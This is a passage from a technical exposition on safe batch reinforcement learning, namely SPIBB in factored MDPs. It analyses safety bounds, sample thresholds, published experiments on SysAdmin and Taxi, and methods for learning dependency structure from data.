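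Averaged over the three possible starts, the estimated improvement is about 0.33. As the batch grows, the algorithm can use higher thresholds, so ε approaches zero and the theorem guarantees nearly all of this improvement. But the new policy is actually about 32 worse than the baseline. Flat SPIBB would be safe here, because it would never start pump 3 in a state where the baseline had not.

A different convention, under which M̂ uses the worst possible outcome after a missing component, would prevent this particular failure. But the same problem could occur if the pipe burst only some of the time and the baseline had reached the dangerous state once or twice without a burst, because M̂ would then predict that running all three pumps was harmless.

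### A bound that covers untried actions

It is possible to bound the loss without long actions, by allowing for errors on bootstrapped pairs explicitly. This derivation uses a standard identity for comparing a policy's value in two models and is not part of the published SPIBB theory. Let B(π) be the expected number of bootstrapped pairs that policy π uses in M̂, with later ones discounted in the same way as rewards. With known rewards, and an L1 error of at most ε on all other pairs,

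|V(π, M*) − V(π, M̂)| ≤ γV_max [ ε/(1−γ) + 2B(π) ].

The 2 is the largest possible L1 error, which the bound assumes for every bootstrapped pair. Applying it to both policies gives an admissible loss of

ζ = 2γεV_max/(1−γ) + 2γV_max [ B(π) + B(π_b) ] − [ V(π, M̂) − V(π_b, M̂) ].

B(π) is easy to compute because it is the value of π in M̂ when the reward is 1 for each bootstrapped pair and 0 for all other pairs. In the pump example, the new policy has B(π) = 0.99 from the state in which pumps 1 and 2 are on. The extra term is then about 196, enough to cover the true loss.

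This bound is informative only when the new policy almost never visits bootstrapped (poorly sampled) pairs. With γ = 0.99, a policy that spends 1% of its discounted time on these pairs has B(π) = 1, which makes the extra term almost 2V_max, the most that any policy can lose.

Changing the algorithm may be more practical. A rarely tried action could be exempt from bootstrapping only if the baseline's own actions in the predicted next states also have enough samples. This would block the fatal action in the pump example, but the rule's safety in general would still need a proof.

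### Can the factor |X|² be reduced?

The factor |X|² arises because Strehl's lemma bounds the joint error by the sum of the component errors, so each component error must be |X| times smaller than the joint error. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so making it |X| times smaller takes |X|² times as many samples.

Adding up the errors usually overstates the joint error, because errors in different factors partly cancel. If the estimated probability of heads is 0.52 for each of eight fair coins, each coin has an L1 error of 0.04 and the lemma's bound on the joint error is 0.32, but the true joint error is about 0.09. The bound is nearly tight for events that almost never happen, such as failures among eight machines that never fail but have an estimated failure probability of 2% each. However, frequency estimates of such rare events are seldom that far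 off unless there are very few samples.

A better bound comes from measuring component errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. For products, the KL divergence of the whole is exactly the sum of the divergences of the parts. Pinsker's inequality converts it back into an L1 error:

‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≤ √( 2 KL(P̂‖P) ) = √( 2 [ KL(P̂_1‖P_1) + … + KL(P̂_|X|‖P_|X|) ] ).

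For the eight coins this gives 0.11, much closer to the truth. To keep the joint error within ε, each component may now have a KL divergence of ε²/(2|X|). For a yes/no factor with n samples, the probability that the divergence reaches x is at most 2 exp(−nx). Dividing δ over the |Q| components as before gives

m_i = (2|X|/ε²) log( 2|Q|/δ ).

So |X| replaces |X|², and the rest of the formula is unchanged. This threshold is again derived from standard inequalities and is not a published SPIBB threshold. Hellinger distance, which is also well suited to products, reduces |X|² to |X| too, but the usual conversion through it requires twice as many samples. The remaining |X| is unavoidable if the threshold must control the joint L1 error, because with fair coins that error grows with the square root of the number of coins.

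Factors with more than two values need a more general bound on the KL divergence. The classical bound, from the method of types, multiplies exp(−nx) by the number of frequency tables that n samples could produce. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) improves on it for every sample size and number of values, with the largest gains when there are many values. The improved bound would be the natural choice for room temperatures with ten or more levels.

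Research on exploration in factored environments has also produced sharper results on regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with an optimal policy. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, note that an algorithm designed for all Markov decision processes needs time at least proportional to |S||A| to guarantee a near-optimal policy. They show that when the factored structure is known, regret grows only polynomially in the number of parameters. Tian, Qian and Sra, in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, achieve the best possible rate for a rich class of known structures.

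These results do not directly give a count threshold for SPIBB. Regret sums losses over the steps an agent takes, whereas SPIBB's threshold must ensure that the estimates for all non-bootstrapped state-action pairs are accurate simultaneously.

### One test for all factors together

The KL argument would also allow a less rigid rule for bootstrapping. The published thresholds give every factor an equal share of the permitted error, so a single poorly sampled factor is enough to bootstrap a pair. But the bound only limits the sum. For yes/no factors, it would be enough to require

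(1/n_1 + … + 1/n_|X|) · log(2|Q|/δ) ≤ ε²/2,

where n_i is the number of samples of the component that the pair uses for factor X_i. (The logarithm again needs an additional log N because the counts are random.) Suppose that seven of eight machines have so many samples that their errors are negligible. The eighth then needs about one eighth as many samples as under the equal split with KL divergence, and roughly 1/64 as many as the published threshold requires.

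The same sum could be used in a variant of SPIBB that has no hard threshold. The flat algorithm in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) takes an error estimate e(s,a) for each state-action pair and limits how far the policy can move from the baseline in each state. The size of the change in each action's probability, weighted by e(s,a) and summed over actions, must stay within a fixed budget. A factored version could compute e(s,a) from the component counts, so that a moderately uncertain prediction would allow a small policy change instead of none. Actions the baseline had never tried would then also have finite error estimates, so this version would need a separate way to handle the pump example.

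## How much data does known structure save?

The factored threshold m_i avoids the exponential term 2^|S| of the flat threshold but adds a factor |X|². How much data this saves depends on the size of the environment, the tightness of the flat bound used for comparison, and how evenly the batch covers the states.

### The two published thresholds

Take the SysAdmin ring of 8 machines, with an L1 error of ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05. The flat threshold is

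m = (2/0.1²) · log( 2,304 · 2²⁵⁶ / 0.05 ) ≈ 37,600

samples of each state-action pair. If the batch covers all 2,304 pairs evenly, it must contain about 87 million transitions (recorded steps). The factored threshold is

m_i = (2 · 8²/0.1²) · log( 576 · 2² / 0.05 ) ≈ 137,000

samples of each component, nearly four times as many. The logarithm falls from 188 to about 11, but the factor |X|² = 64 more than cancels this.

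The total is still lower because there are far fewer components to cover. Each machine has 72 components, one for each combination of its 8 parent settings and the 9 actions. Covering them takes 72 × 137,000 transitions, or about 10 million. The same transitions also cover the other seven machines, since each transition provides a sample for every machine. Structure reduces the data requirement by a factor of about nine.

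With 16 machines, the flat total is about 10¹³ transitions and the factored total is about 84 million. The flat total grows quickly because both the threshold and the number of pairs increase with the number of joint states.

An ε of 0.1 is useful only for comparison, because without estimated improvement the theorem rules nothing out here unless ε is below 0.005. All these thresholds are proportional to 1/ε², so lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.005 multiplies every total by 400 and leaves the ratios unchanged. For 8 machines, the factored total becomes about 4 billion transitions, or 100 million episodes of 40 steps.

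### A tighter flat bound

Much of the factored method's advantage at 8 machines arises because the flat bound is loose. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) derives a tighter version without the 2^|S| term, which Engelen and colleagues cite.

The proof treats each transition as a chain of yes/no steps. The first step determines whether the next state is s₁. If it is not, the second determines whether it is s₂, and so on. These steps are linked by auxiliary states, which earn no reward and add no discounting. Each step has only two outcomes, so the term 2^|S| becomes 2². The auxiliary states increase the number of states to at most |S|²|A|, but this number appears only in the logarithm. The chain is used only in the proof, and the SPIBB algorithm is unchanged.

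Without counting estimated improvement, the resulting threshold is

m = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · log( 8|S|²|A|²/δ ).

The admissible loss ζ should be squared in the formula. Engelen and colleagues print it without the square, which must be a misprint, since halving the loss takes four times as much data.

We can compare this with the other thresholds by setting ζ = 4εV_max/(1−γ), the error term in the SPIBB theorems. The factor in front of the logarithm then becomes 2/ε², as in the older flat formula. For 8 machines and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 4,100 samples per pair, or 9.5 million transitions in total, slightly fewer than the factored method needs.

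The factored threshold is loose too, so the table also includes the version based on KL divergence for a fairer comparison. All figures assume evenly spread data.

| Threshold | 8 machines, samples per count | 8 machines, total transitions | 16 machines, samples per count | 16 machines, total transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, original | 37,600 | 87 million | 9.1 million | 10 trillion |
| Flat, tighter | 4,100 | 9.5 million | 6,600 | 7.3 billion |
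| Factored, published | 137,000 | 9.9 million | 618,000 | 84 million |
| Factored, with KL divergence | 16,000 | 1.2 million | 36,000 | 5 million |

At 8 machines, the published factored threshold has no advantage over the best flat one. At 16 machines, it requires about 87 times less data, because the flat method must still cover 1.1 million state-action pairs, however few samples each one needs. With the tighter version of both thresholds, the factored method needs about 8 times less data at 8 machines and almost 1,500 times less at 16.

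The tighter flat bound limits the loss ζ, but not the L1 error. If all 256 next states are equally likely, 4,100 samples give an average L1 error of about 0.2, twice the ε used in the comparison. The bound therefore cannot rely on predicting the whole distribution accurately.

The published proof does not quite establish this. It treats the auxiliary steps as bootstrapped, which makes them part of the long actions in the SPIBB proof. A long action can then end only in an ordinary state. There may be many of those, but the proof applies Weissman's inequality as if there were two possible endings. A bound of roughly this size is still plausible. The value of an action depends on the average value of the next state, and if the state values are fixed in advance, the error in estimating one such average does not grow with the number of possible states. In SPIBB, the values come from the same batch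 as the transition estimates, so a proof would have to account for that dependence.

### Common states and rare states

Real batches do not cover all states evenly, and SPIBB does not need them to, since it can improve the policy wherever the counts are high enough. Suppose that each of the 8 machines is up 90% of the time, independently of the others, and that the baseline takes all 9 actions equally often. With the original flat threshold and the published factored one, a state-action pair escapes bootstrapping after roughly the following number of transitions:

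| Present state | Flat | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| All machines up | 0.8 million | 1.7 million |
| One machine down | 7.1 million | 15 million |
| Two machines down, at least three places apart | 64 million | 15 million |
| All machines down | 34 trillion | 1.2 billion |

The flat method is faster in the most common states. The whole network is up 43% of the time and a given group of three neighbours 73% of the time, so pooling adds too few samples to make up for a factored threshold that is almost four times higher. Pooling helps much more in unusual states. Two distant failures seldom occur together, but each is common on its own, and the factored method can combine samples in which they occur separately. The tighter thresholds reduce both columns about ninefold, so the pattern stays the same.

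An algorithm could use both tests, giving each half of δ, and exempt a pair that passes either one. This would raise both thresholds only slightly. In SysAdmin, though, the states that the flat method covers first are the least useful, because there is nothing to repair when every machine is up.

### The Taxi experiment

The first experimental evidence comes from Simão and Spaan, who gave the factored algorithms the correct structure and tested them on SysAdmin and Taxi, which Thomas Dietterich introduced in 1998. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes Taxi as a problem in which a taxi starts on a random square of a 5-by-5 grid and has to fetch and deliver a passenger. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger or put them down. An illegal pickup or putdown incurs a 10-point penalty.

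Four variables describe the state: the taxi's row, its column, the passenger's location and the destination. The passenger can be at one of four stops or in the taxi, and the destination is one of the four stops. This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 joint states and, with 6 actions, 3,000 state-action pairs. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

The baseline was a softmax policy, which gives every action some probability and gives higher-value actions more. Simão and Spaan generated a batch of data with it, ran each algorithm on the batch, and measured the new policy's average return over 1,000 simulated episodes. They repeated this 1,000 times for each batch size. They judged safety by the 1% quantile, the average return that only the worst 1% of results fall below.

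They compared the two versions of SPIBB, flat and factored, with "basic" algorithms that simply optimise the policy in M̂. With 50 trajectories in the batch, the results were:

| Algorithm | Mean | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.91 | −27.09 |
| Basic RL, flat | −16.43 | −27.24 |
| Basic RL, factored | 5.56 | −4.71 |
| Π_b-SPIBB, flat | −24.36 | −26.54 |
| Π_b-SPIBB, factored | −5.94 | −9.72 |
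| Π_≤b-SPIBB, flat | −16.6 | −19.7 |
| Π_≤b-SPIBB, factored | −1.08 | −4.32 |

(The baseline's own quantile is below its mean because 1,000 episodes measure a policy's value only approximately.)

Flat Π_b-SPIBB improved the baseline's mean return by only about 1.5 points, while the factored version improved it by 20. Even the factored version's 1% quantile was far above the baseline.

The counts explain most of this difference. Fifty trajectories contain at most 10,000 transitions, or about 3 per state-action pair, and the flat threshold in this experiment was 10. But the taxi's next square depends only on its current square and the action, not on the passenger or the destination. Pooling over those two variables leaves 25 squares and 6 actions, so the average count is up to 67, above the factored threshold of 20.

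Factored basic RL has the best mean, even though it has no safety mechanism. Its 1% quantile is also much better than that of factored Π_b-SPIBB and almost equal to that of the relaxed version. At this batch size, the accurate model was enough to keep the policies safe, and copying the baseline mostly lowered performance. Picking up and putting down the passenger depend on more variables than moving does, so factored SPIBB probably still had to copy the baseline's mistakes with those actions. Bootstrapping helped when the batch had only a few trajectories. Both basic algorithms then produced policies worse than the baseline, while all four SPIBB algorithms remained safe.

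Simão and Spaan say that their method needs "potentially one order of magnitude smaller" numbers of samples than the flat algorithm does. The reported difference in Taxi is smaller for the version with a safety theorem. Factored Π_b-SPIBB began to improve on the baseline with 20 trajectories, and flat Π_b-SPIBB with 50. The relaxed factored version, which has no such theorem, already improved on the baseline with 5.

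### The SysAdmin experiments

The results were similar with a softmax baseline in SysAdmin, but the relaxed algorithms had a larger advantage over the strict ones. The number of pairs that the factored algorithms bootstrapped fell sharply between 20 and 200 trajectories. At 200 trajectories, these algorithms had stopped bootstrapping and did as well as factored basic RL.

We would expect the change at about this point because the factored threshold in this experiment is 10. Twenty trajectories contain 800 transitions, so each of a machine's 72 components has 11 samples on average. Some parent settings are much rarer than others, which is why the drop continues up to 200 trajectories. The flat algorithm had a threshold of 50 and 2,304 pairs to cover, so it would need 2,880 trajectories to average 50 samples per pair.

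A second SysAdmin experiment used a deterministic baseline that always took the action with the second-highest expected value, so every state had a better action. Only the factored algorithms improved on this baseline. Pooling samples across states reduced the factored model's average L1 error to about 0.5, which was low enough that some state-action pairs were not bootstrapped. The flat model's error fell only slightly.

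This is the clearest practical advantage of the factored method, but the method's safety proof does not cover it. Mistakes appear to do less harm in SysAdmin than in the pump example, since rebooting a machine does not put the rest of the network into a dangerous state that the baseline would have avoided. The experiment shows that generalising to untried actions can work well, but not how often it would fail in other environments.

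### Thresholds chosen by testing

The thresholds in these experiments are thousands of times lower than the theoretical ones. Simão and Spaan searched in each environment for the lowest thresholds at which the algorithms remained safe. They found m = 10 and m_i = 20 for Taxi, and m = 50 and m_i = 10 for SysAdmin.

Solving the threshold formula for ε shows what the theorem guarantees at these settings. For factored SPIBB in SysAdmin,

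ε = √( (2 · 8²/10) · log( 576 · 2² / 0.05 ) ) ≈ 11.7.

An L1 error can never exceed 2, so neither this bound nor the 2.7 from the flat setting of 50 constrains it. The tighter bounds do not give a useful guarantee for either setting. With KL divergence, the factored figure is still about 4. With the tighter flat bound, ε falls to 0.9, but the corresponding bound on the loss is more than 360V_max, and no policy can lose more than 2V_max. In Taxi, the flat setting gives 8.5 and the factored one at least 3.9. The theorem therefore does not explain the safety that Simão and Spaan observed in their experiments.

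Flat SPIBB had the same problem from the start. Laroche and colleagues point out that in all their experiments, an earlier bound by Petrik and colleagues, which depends on the least-sampled pair in the batch, would be trivial. In SPIBB, the user chooses the threshold and can in principle set it high enough for a guarantee, but the values in Laroche and colleagues' grid experiment are far too low. At one of these values, m = 20, with 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, the theorem's error term is at least 120V_max for any failure probability.

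Even with the tighter analysis, Wienhöft and colleagues calculate that a modest guarantee for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions (γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1) would take over 10 million samples of every state-action pair, which they call "infeasible in practice". In their experiments they therefore start from a hand-picked threshold, compute the loss that the old theory allows at that value, and find the lower threshold at which the new theory allows the same loss. On the grid problem, their best version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB. This is a real gain in efficiency, but the guarantee at the lower threshold is as empty as the one it was derived from.

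The hand-picked values have some justification because the formulas assume the worst possible distributions and add up every error as if all of them hurt the policy. In a typical environment, many errors cancel or affect actions that the policy never takes. The worst-case allowance also seems to differ between the two methods. In SysAdmin, the original formulas put the factored threshold at almost four times the flat one, but the lowest safe factored threshold turned out to be a fifth of the lowest safe flat one. By this measure, the formulas understate how much data structure saves. Ten samples give a fair estimate of whether one machine will stay up, but a very poor estimate of a distribution over 256 network states.

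The experiments give limited evidence of safety, because Simão and Spaan used tests to select the lowest thresholds that kept the algorithms safe. That selection partly explains why the algorithms were safe at those thresholds. The 1% quantile also depends on only the ten worst of 1,000 runs, so the experiments could have missed rarer failures. The comparison of data requirements is more informative, because they selected thresholds for both the flat and factored methods in the same way.

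An operator with a single batch could not carry out such a search, because it requires many fresh batches and a way to measure each new policy's true value, either in a simulator or on the real system. Borrowing a threshold from a similar problem is also risky. When Simão later ran SysAdmin with 9 machines instead of 8, the factored threshold stayed at 10, but the flat one rose from 50 to 100.

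## Can the structure be learned from the same data?

Factored SPIBB needs an expert who knows which factors depend on which. In a system with dozens of variables, hardly anyone could list every dependency correctly. In *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (2019), Simão and Spaan replace the expert with a procedure that infers each factor's parents from the same batch used to estimate the probabilities. The user only has to provide the in-degree d.

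Learning the structure is riskier than estimating probabilities for a known one, because a missed parent causes an error that more data will not remove. The algorithm therefore changes the policy only where the parents can be identified clearly enough from the batch, and copies the baseline elsewhere.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

The algorithm, Structure Learning Π_b-SPIBB, runs a separate learner for each factor and action pair. In a SysAdmin network with 9 machines and 10 actions, it runs 90 learners, each predicting whether one machine will be up after one action. Given a state, a learner returns either a distribution over its factor's next value or "I don't know".

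1. Create the |X||A| learners, each with a target accuracy of ε/|X| and a failure probability of δ/(|X||A|).
2. Give each learner all the recorded steps on which the baseline took its action.
3. For every state-action pair, query the |X| learners for that action.
4. If any of them returns "I don't know", bootstrap the pair. Otherwise, multiply their distributions to predict the next state.
5. Optimise the policy in the resulting model, as in flat SPIBB.

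Factored SPIBB with known structure is a special case. Its learners are given the parents and return "I don't know" whenever the parents' current values have fewer than m_i samples.

The safety theorem requires learners that meet a standard which Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, introduced under the abbreviation KWIK. A KWIK learner receives inputs one at a time, in any order, and must either predict or return "I don't know". If it returns "I don't know", it then observes the outcome. With probability at least 1−δ, two conditions have to hold over the whole run:

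- Every prediction is within the target accuracy of the truth.
- The number of "I don't know" answers stays below a limit that grows only polynomially as the accuracy and confidence requirements become stricter.

Li and colleagues designed the framework for agents that can explore, where "I don't know" marks a part of the environment worth visiting.

In SPIBB, safety depends only on the accuracy condition. A learner that always returned "I don't know" would make the algorithm return the baseline, which is safe. The limit on the number of "I don't know" answers assumes that each one leads to a new observation, so it does not carry over to a fixed batch. A KWIK learner therefore does not guarantee any improvement over the baseline.

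Simão and Spaan prove that if the learners are KWIK and d is correct, the theorem for known structure still holds, with the same admissible loss. Each learner's accuracy guarantee covers every state, so the proof only has to divide δ among the |X||A| learners rather than all |Q| transition components. The guarantee also allows inputs that depend on earlier outcomes, so it covers the random sample counts that the proof for known structure does not account for. But the proof bounds only one-step errors, so it has the same gap as before for long actions.

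### Comparing every pair of candidates

Simão and Spaan try two structure learners from earlier work on exploration. Both start with every set of d factors as a candidate parent set. This also works for a factor with fewer than d parents, because a candidate set may include irrelevant factors.

Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007), in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*, proposed a learner that Simão and Spaan call SL. It relies on the fact that once a prediction takes the true parents into account, adding other factors doesn't change it. In a given state, SL accepts a candidate if it passes two tests:

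- For every other candidate, the batch contains at least m samples in which all the factors in both sets had their present values.
- The estimates from these combined sets differ from one another by an L1 distance of at most ε₁.

SL then returns one of the estimates. If no candidate passes, it returns "I don't know".

The accepted candidate may be the wrong set, but its prediction should still be accurate. If d is large enough, at least one of the combined sets contains all the true parents, so its estimate is close to the truth. The other sets' estimates are within ε₁ of that estimate.

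The tests take a lot of computation, though. With 9 machines and d = 3, each learner has 84 candidates, which form 84 × 83 / 2 = 3,486 pairs. The 90 learners have 313,740 pairs in total. With 20 factors and d = 4, a single learner would have 4,845 candidates and 11.7 million pairs.

SL also needs more data than an algorithm that is given the parents. A machine's three true parents have 8 possible settings, while two candidate parent sets with no machine in common cover six machines, which have 64. If the data are spread evenly, collecting an average of 10 samples per setting and action takes 160 trajectories of 40 steps, compared with 20 when the structure is known.

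### Discarding candidates that predict badly

The other learner comes from *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009), which compares the task to a newcomer's choice of which of a town's k weather forecasters to trust. The newcomer can write down each forecaster's stated chance of rain every morning, then note that evening whether it rained. In structure learning, each candidate parent set is a forecaster that predicts the factor's next value from the frequencies in the batch.

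After each recorded step, the k-meteorologists learner gives each candidate a squared error of (1 − p̂)², where p̂ is the probability the candidate assigned to the value that occurred. It keeps a running comparison for each pair of candidates that disagree, and after c disagreements it discards the one with the larger total error. It predicts by averaging the surviving candidates' estimates if each candidate has at least m samples for the current values of its factors and all the estimates are within ε₁ of one another. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

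In the version of SysAdmin that Diuk and colleagues use, a working machine fails with probability 0.05 if both neighbours are up and 0.35 if one is down. Suppose the left neighbour is down half the time and the right one never is. A candidate with the true parents predicts that the machine will stay up with probability 0.95 or 0.65, depending on the left neighbour. A candidate without the left neighbour predicts 0.80 in both cases, so its squared error is larger by an average of 0.15² = 0.0225 per step.

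That difference is small compared with the random variation from one step to the next, which has a standard deviation of about 0.11. After 100 disagreements, the wrong candidate would still have the smaller total error about 2% of the time, which is too often because the correct set must beat 83 other candidates. After 2,000 disagreements, the chance of discarding the correct set in this comparison is negligible. The threshold c therefore has to be large, which makes the learner slow to start.

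In theory, k-meteorologists still needs fewer samples than SL to find the structure. Diuk and colleagues show that the number it needs grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of candidates, whereas the bound for SL grows with k². They also prove that no KWIK learner can improve on their rate for choosing among k forecasters by more than a constant factor. They tested both learners in agents that could explore. In a simulated stock market, the k-meteorologists agent did as well as an agent that had the true structure, within the margin of error over 10 runs. In SysAdmin with 8 machines, it found the structure much faster than the SL agent.

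These results are for factors with two values. With more values, the squared error that Simão and Spaan use can favor the wrong candidate. Suppose, in an example not taken from their paper, that a factor has five possible values and one yes/no parent, which is "yes" half the time. If the parent is "yes", the factor always takes its first value. If it is "no", the factor takes the first value with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.05. A candidate that includes the parent has an average error of 0.106. A candidate that leaves it out predicts the first value with probability 0.9 and has an average error of 0.104, so the learner would eventually discard the correct candidate.

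The error must account for the whole predicted distribution to avoid this. Summing the squared differences between prediction and outcome over all five values gives 0.175 for the correct candidate and 0.188 for the wrong one. The flaw probably did not affect the published experiments. SysAdmin has only yes/no factors. Moves in the usual version of Taxi are deterministic, so a correct candidate makes no errors there once it has seen each case.

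### Combinations that the batch does not contain

Neither SL nor k-meteorologists would make the mistake in the pump example, where the known-structure algorithm bursts the pipe by starting a third pump while two others are on. The pipe has four parents, so d must be at least 4, and at least one candidate with the true parents contains both pump 1 and pump 2. The baseline never chose "start" with both pumps on, so the batch has no samples for that candidate in this state. Both learners therefore return "I don't know", and the new policy waits, as the baseline does.

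The known-structure algorithm can use runs with only one pump on to predict what happens when both are on, because the expert has confirmed that the pumps do not affect each other. Without the expert, the algorithm has to rule out such an effect from the batch, which it can do only if the batch includes runs with both pumps on. Learning the structure therefore makes the algorithm more cautious about untried actions, but also less able to use them.

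The safety proof still has a gap despite this caution. Whether the next state is dangerous may depend on d factors, each with d parents of its own, so up to d² current factors can matter. But SL checks combinations of at most 2d factors, and k-meteorologists checks combinations of only d.

### Results on three small problems

Simão and Spaan tested both learners on Taxi, on SysAdmin with 9 machines, and on Stock-Trading, a simulated market with three sectors of two stocks each. They used the same procedure as in their known-structure experiments with softmax baselines, but ran 50 repetitions for each batch size. They compared the results with those of flat SPIBB and factored SPIBB with known structure.

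They chose the parameters to keep the data requirement low while the policies remained safe:

| Method | Parameter | Taxi | SysAdmin | Stock-Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | m | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Known structure | m_i | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| SL | m | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| SL | ε₁ | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| k-meteorologists | m | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| k-meteorologists | ε₁ | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| k-meteorologists | c | 2,000 | 2,000 | 300 |

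Learned structure saved the most data in Stock-Trading. Factored SPIBB found the optimal policy with about 50 trajectories when given the structure, and with 200 when it learned the structure using k-meteorologists. The flat algorithm, which ignores structure, needed 10,000. Simão and Spaan report similar relative performance in SysAdmin.

In Taxi, learning the structure did not help. Both learners were slightly more conservative than flat SPIBB. Simão and Spaan cite Strehl and colleagues' observation that lists of parents are not the ideal way to describe independence in this problem. For example, the destination affects what happens when the taxi puts the passenger down, but only if the passenger is in the taxi. A list of parents has to include the destination in every case.

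The small number of factors is another likely reason. Taxi has only four, so if d is 2 or more, SL's first test always involves all four. As written, the test then requires 20 samples of the exact joint state, while flat SPIBB with its tuned threshold requires 10. Pooling saves data only when d is much smaller than the number of factors.

These experiments used 50 repetitions, compared with 1,000 in the known-structure experiments, so their evidence of safety is weaker. With 50 repetitions, the 1% quantile is close to the single worst run. A method with a 1% chance of producing a bad policy in each run would produce none in 50 repetitions about 61% of the time. The structure learners also have more parameters to tune than the other methods. Simão and Spaan did not test them with a deterministic baseline, where knowing the structure had given the clearest advantage.

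### How many parents the learners missed

Simão and Spaan also counted how many true parents were missing from the learners' candidates. For SL they used the selected candidate, and for k-meteorologists they averaged over all surviving candidates. Few parents were missing in Taxi because it has only four factors. In SysAdmin and Stock-Trading, both learners missed many parents when the batch was small.

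For k-meteorologists, the number of missing parents fell suddenly at a certain batch size. Until the algorithm starts discarding candidate parent sets, all possible sets remain, and in SysAdmin the average set of three machines contains only one of a machine's three parents. An action that the baseline takes a tenth of the time occurs four times per trajectory, so reaching the threshold of 2,000 disagreements takes at least 500 trajectories. Since ε₁ was 0.00 to two decimal places, the algorithm could hardly make a prediction before then unless all candidates agreed. Most of its comparisons then reach the threshold at about the same time.

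SL's curve is less regular. In SysAdmin and Stock-Trading, the learned structure first improved with more data, then became worse, and later improved again. This happened because Simão and Spaan took a practical shortcut and ignored any combination of values that did not occur in the batch when comparing two candidates. Without the shortcut, SL could not learn the structure of Taxi, where some combinations never occur. In the other two problems, however, a small batch also omits many combinations that can occur. SL at first ignored these and could settle on a structure. As the batch grew, more of them appeared, each with too few samples, and SL went back to returning "I don't know" until it had enough data.

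Because of this shortcut, the safety theorem does not cover SL as Simão and Spaan ran it, and would not have done so even if the thresholds had been as high as the theory requires. SL's accuracy depends on comparing each candidate with all the others, and a combination that never occurs in the batch may be the one that would reveal a missing parent.

### Greedy search in larger problems

Listing every candidate becomes impractical when there are many factors, and both learners need to know d. Diuk and colleagues left open how to learn structure efficiently under weaker assumptions. Chakraborty and Stone (2011), in *Structure Learning in Ergodic Factored MDPs*, present an exploration algorithm that does not need d but requires an ergodic environment, in which every state remains reachable whatever policy the agent follows. That excludes environments with irreversible damage, such as a burst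 pipe. More recent work on exploration, including *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020), likewise studies agents that can keep collecting data.

Hallak, Schnitzler and colleagues (2015) learn structure from a fixed batch in *Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics*. Their algorithm, G-SCOPE, estimates the value of a given policy using data from another policy, but does not search for a better one.

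G-SCOPE builds the parent set of each factor one variable at a time:

1. Start with no parents.
2. For each remaining variable, measure how much the predicted distribution changes when the prediction also takes that variable into account. Use only settings with enough samples, and record the largest L1 difference.
3. Add the variable with the largest difference if it exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, stop.

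Computation grows with the square of the number of variables and does not depend on d. G-SCOPE also adjusts the size of the model to the data. When the batch is small, few settings have enough samples, so G-SCOPE adds few parents.

Adding variables one at a time can miss parents that matter only in combination. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The position of one switch alone gives no information about the light, so G-SCOPE adds neither and predicts that the light is on half the time. SL and k-meteorologists would find the dependency if d is at least 2, because they evaluate both switches together. Adding variables one at a time can also include a variable that is not a parent. Hallak and colleagues give an example in which such a variable looks more informative than either true parent because it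 is correlated with both.

Their error bound therefore relies on assumptions that exclude such cases. The strongest parents must be more informative than any non-parent, non-parents must add little once the strong parents are in the model, and a weak parent must not become much more informative when another is added. Enough data can make the error as small as desired if these assumptions hold exactly, but some error remains if they hold only approximately.

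The bound also depends on how often the recorded policy visited the parent settings that the new policy would visit. It does not require the two policies to visit the same joint states, which is the benefit of a factored model. But if the new policy reaches a parent setting that the data never cover, the bound is infinite. Even with good coverage, the bound is loose because the error term is multiplied by the square of the episode length T. With rewards between 0 and 1 and T = 200, no value can exceed 200, so the bound is informative only if the term in front of T² is below 0.005.

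In experiments on Taxi, G-SCOPE had about the same error as a model with known structure. With very few trajectories, its error was lower, because the known-structure model had too many probabilities to estimate. Hallak and colleagues also generated random environments with 20 yes/no factors, or 1,048,576 joint states, where each factor had up to four parents. With 20 or 200 trajectories, G-SCOPE was slightly less accurate than the known-structure model but far more accurate than methods that do not build a model. In the video game Space Invaders, with the 1,024 bits of the console's memory as factors, G-SCOPE had a much smaller error than the competing methods, which did no better than always predicting a value of zero.

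The success of Hallak and colleagues' method in Taxi contrasts with the results for SPIBB, and part of the difference is probably due to how the method stores the model. In their experiments, it used a decision tree for each action and factor instead of a table covering every combination of the parents' values. A tree can ignore the destination unless the passenger is in the taxi. Simão and Spaan name decision trees as a promising extension of their algorithm.

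G-SCOPE could not simply replace the learners in Structure Learning Π_b-SPIBB, since it has no equivalent of "I don't know" for cases like the two switches. Errors also matter more when an algorithm optimises a policy than when it evaluates one chosen in advance, because the optimal policy in a flawed model tends to be one whose value the model overestimates. It would be safer to compute a new policy from one half of the batch and evaluate it with G-SCOPE on the other half. The evaluation would still need a reliable margin of error to count as a guarantee.

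### A simulated steel plant

Simão describes a more realistic test of flat and factored SPIBB, which Kosiorek ran in 2020 on a simulated steel plant. In the plant, large containers called ladles carry batches of molten scrap through melting, decarburisation, refining and casting. Similar batches have to be cast one after another, and each stage takes an unpredictable amount of time. If a ladle starts too early, it waits in a queue, and if it starts too late, machines stand idle. The existing rule launches each ladle according to the time since the last launch. With this rule as the baseline, both algorithms steadily improved on it, finding policies with higher production and less idle time.

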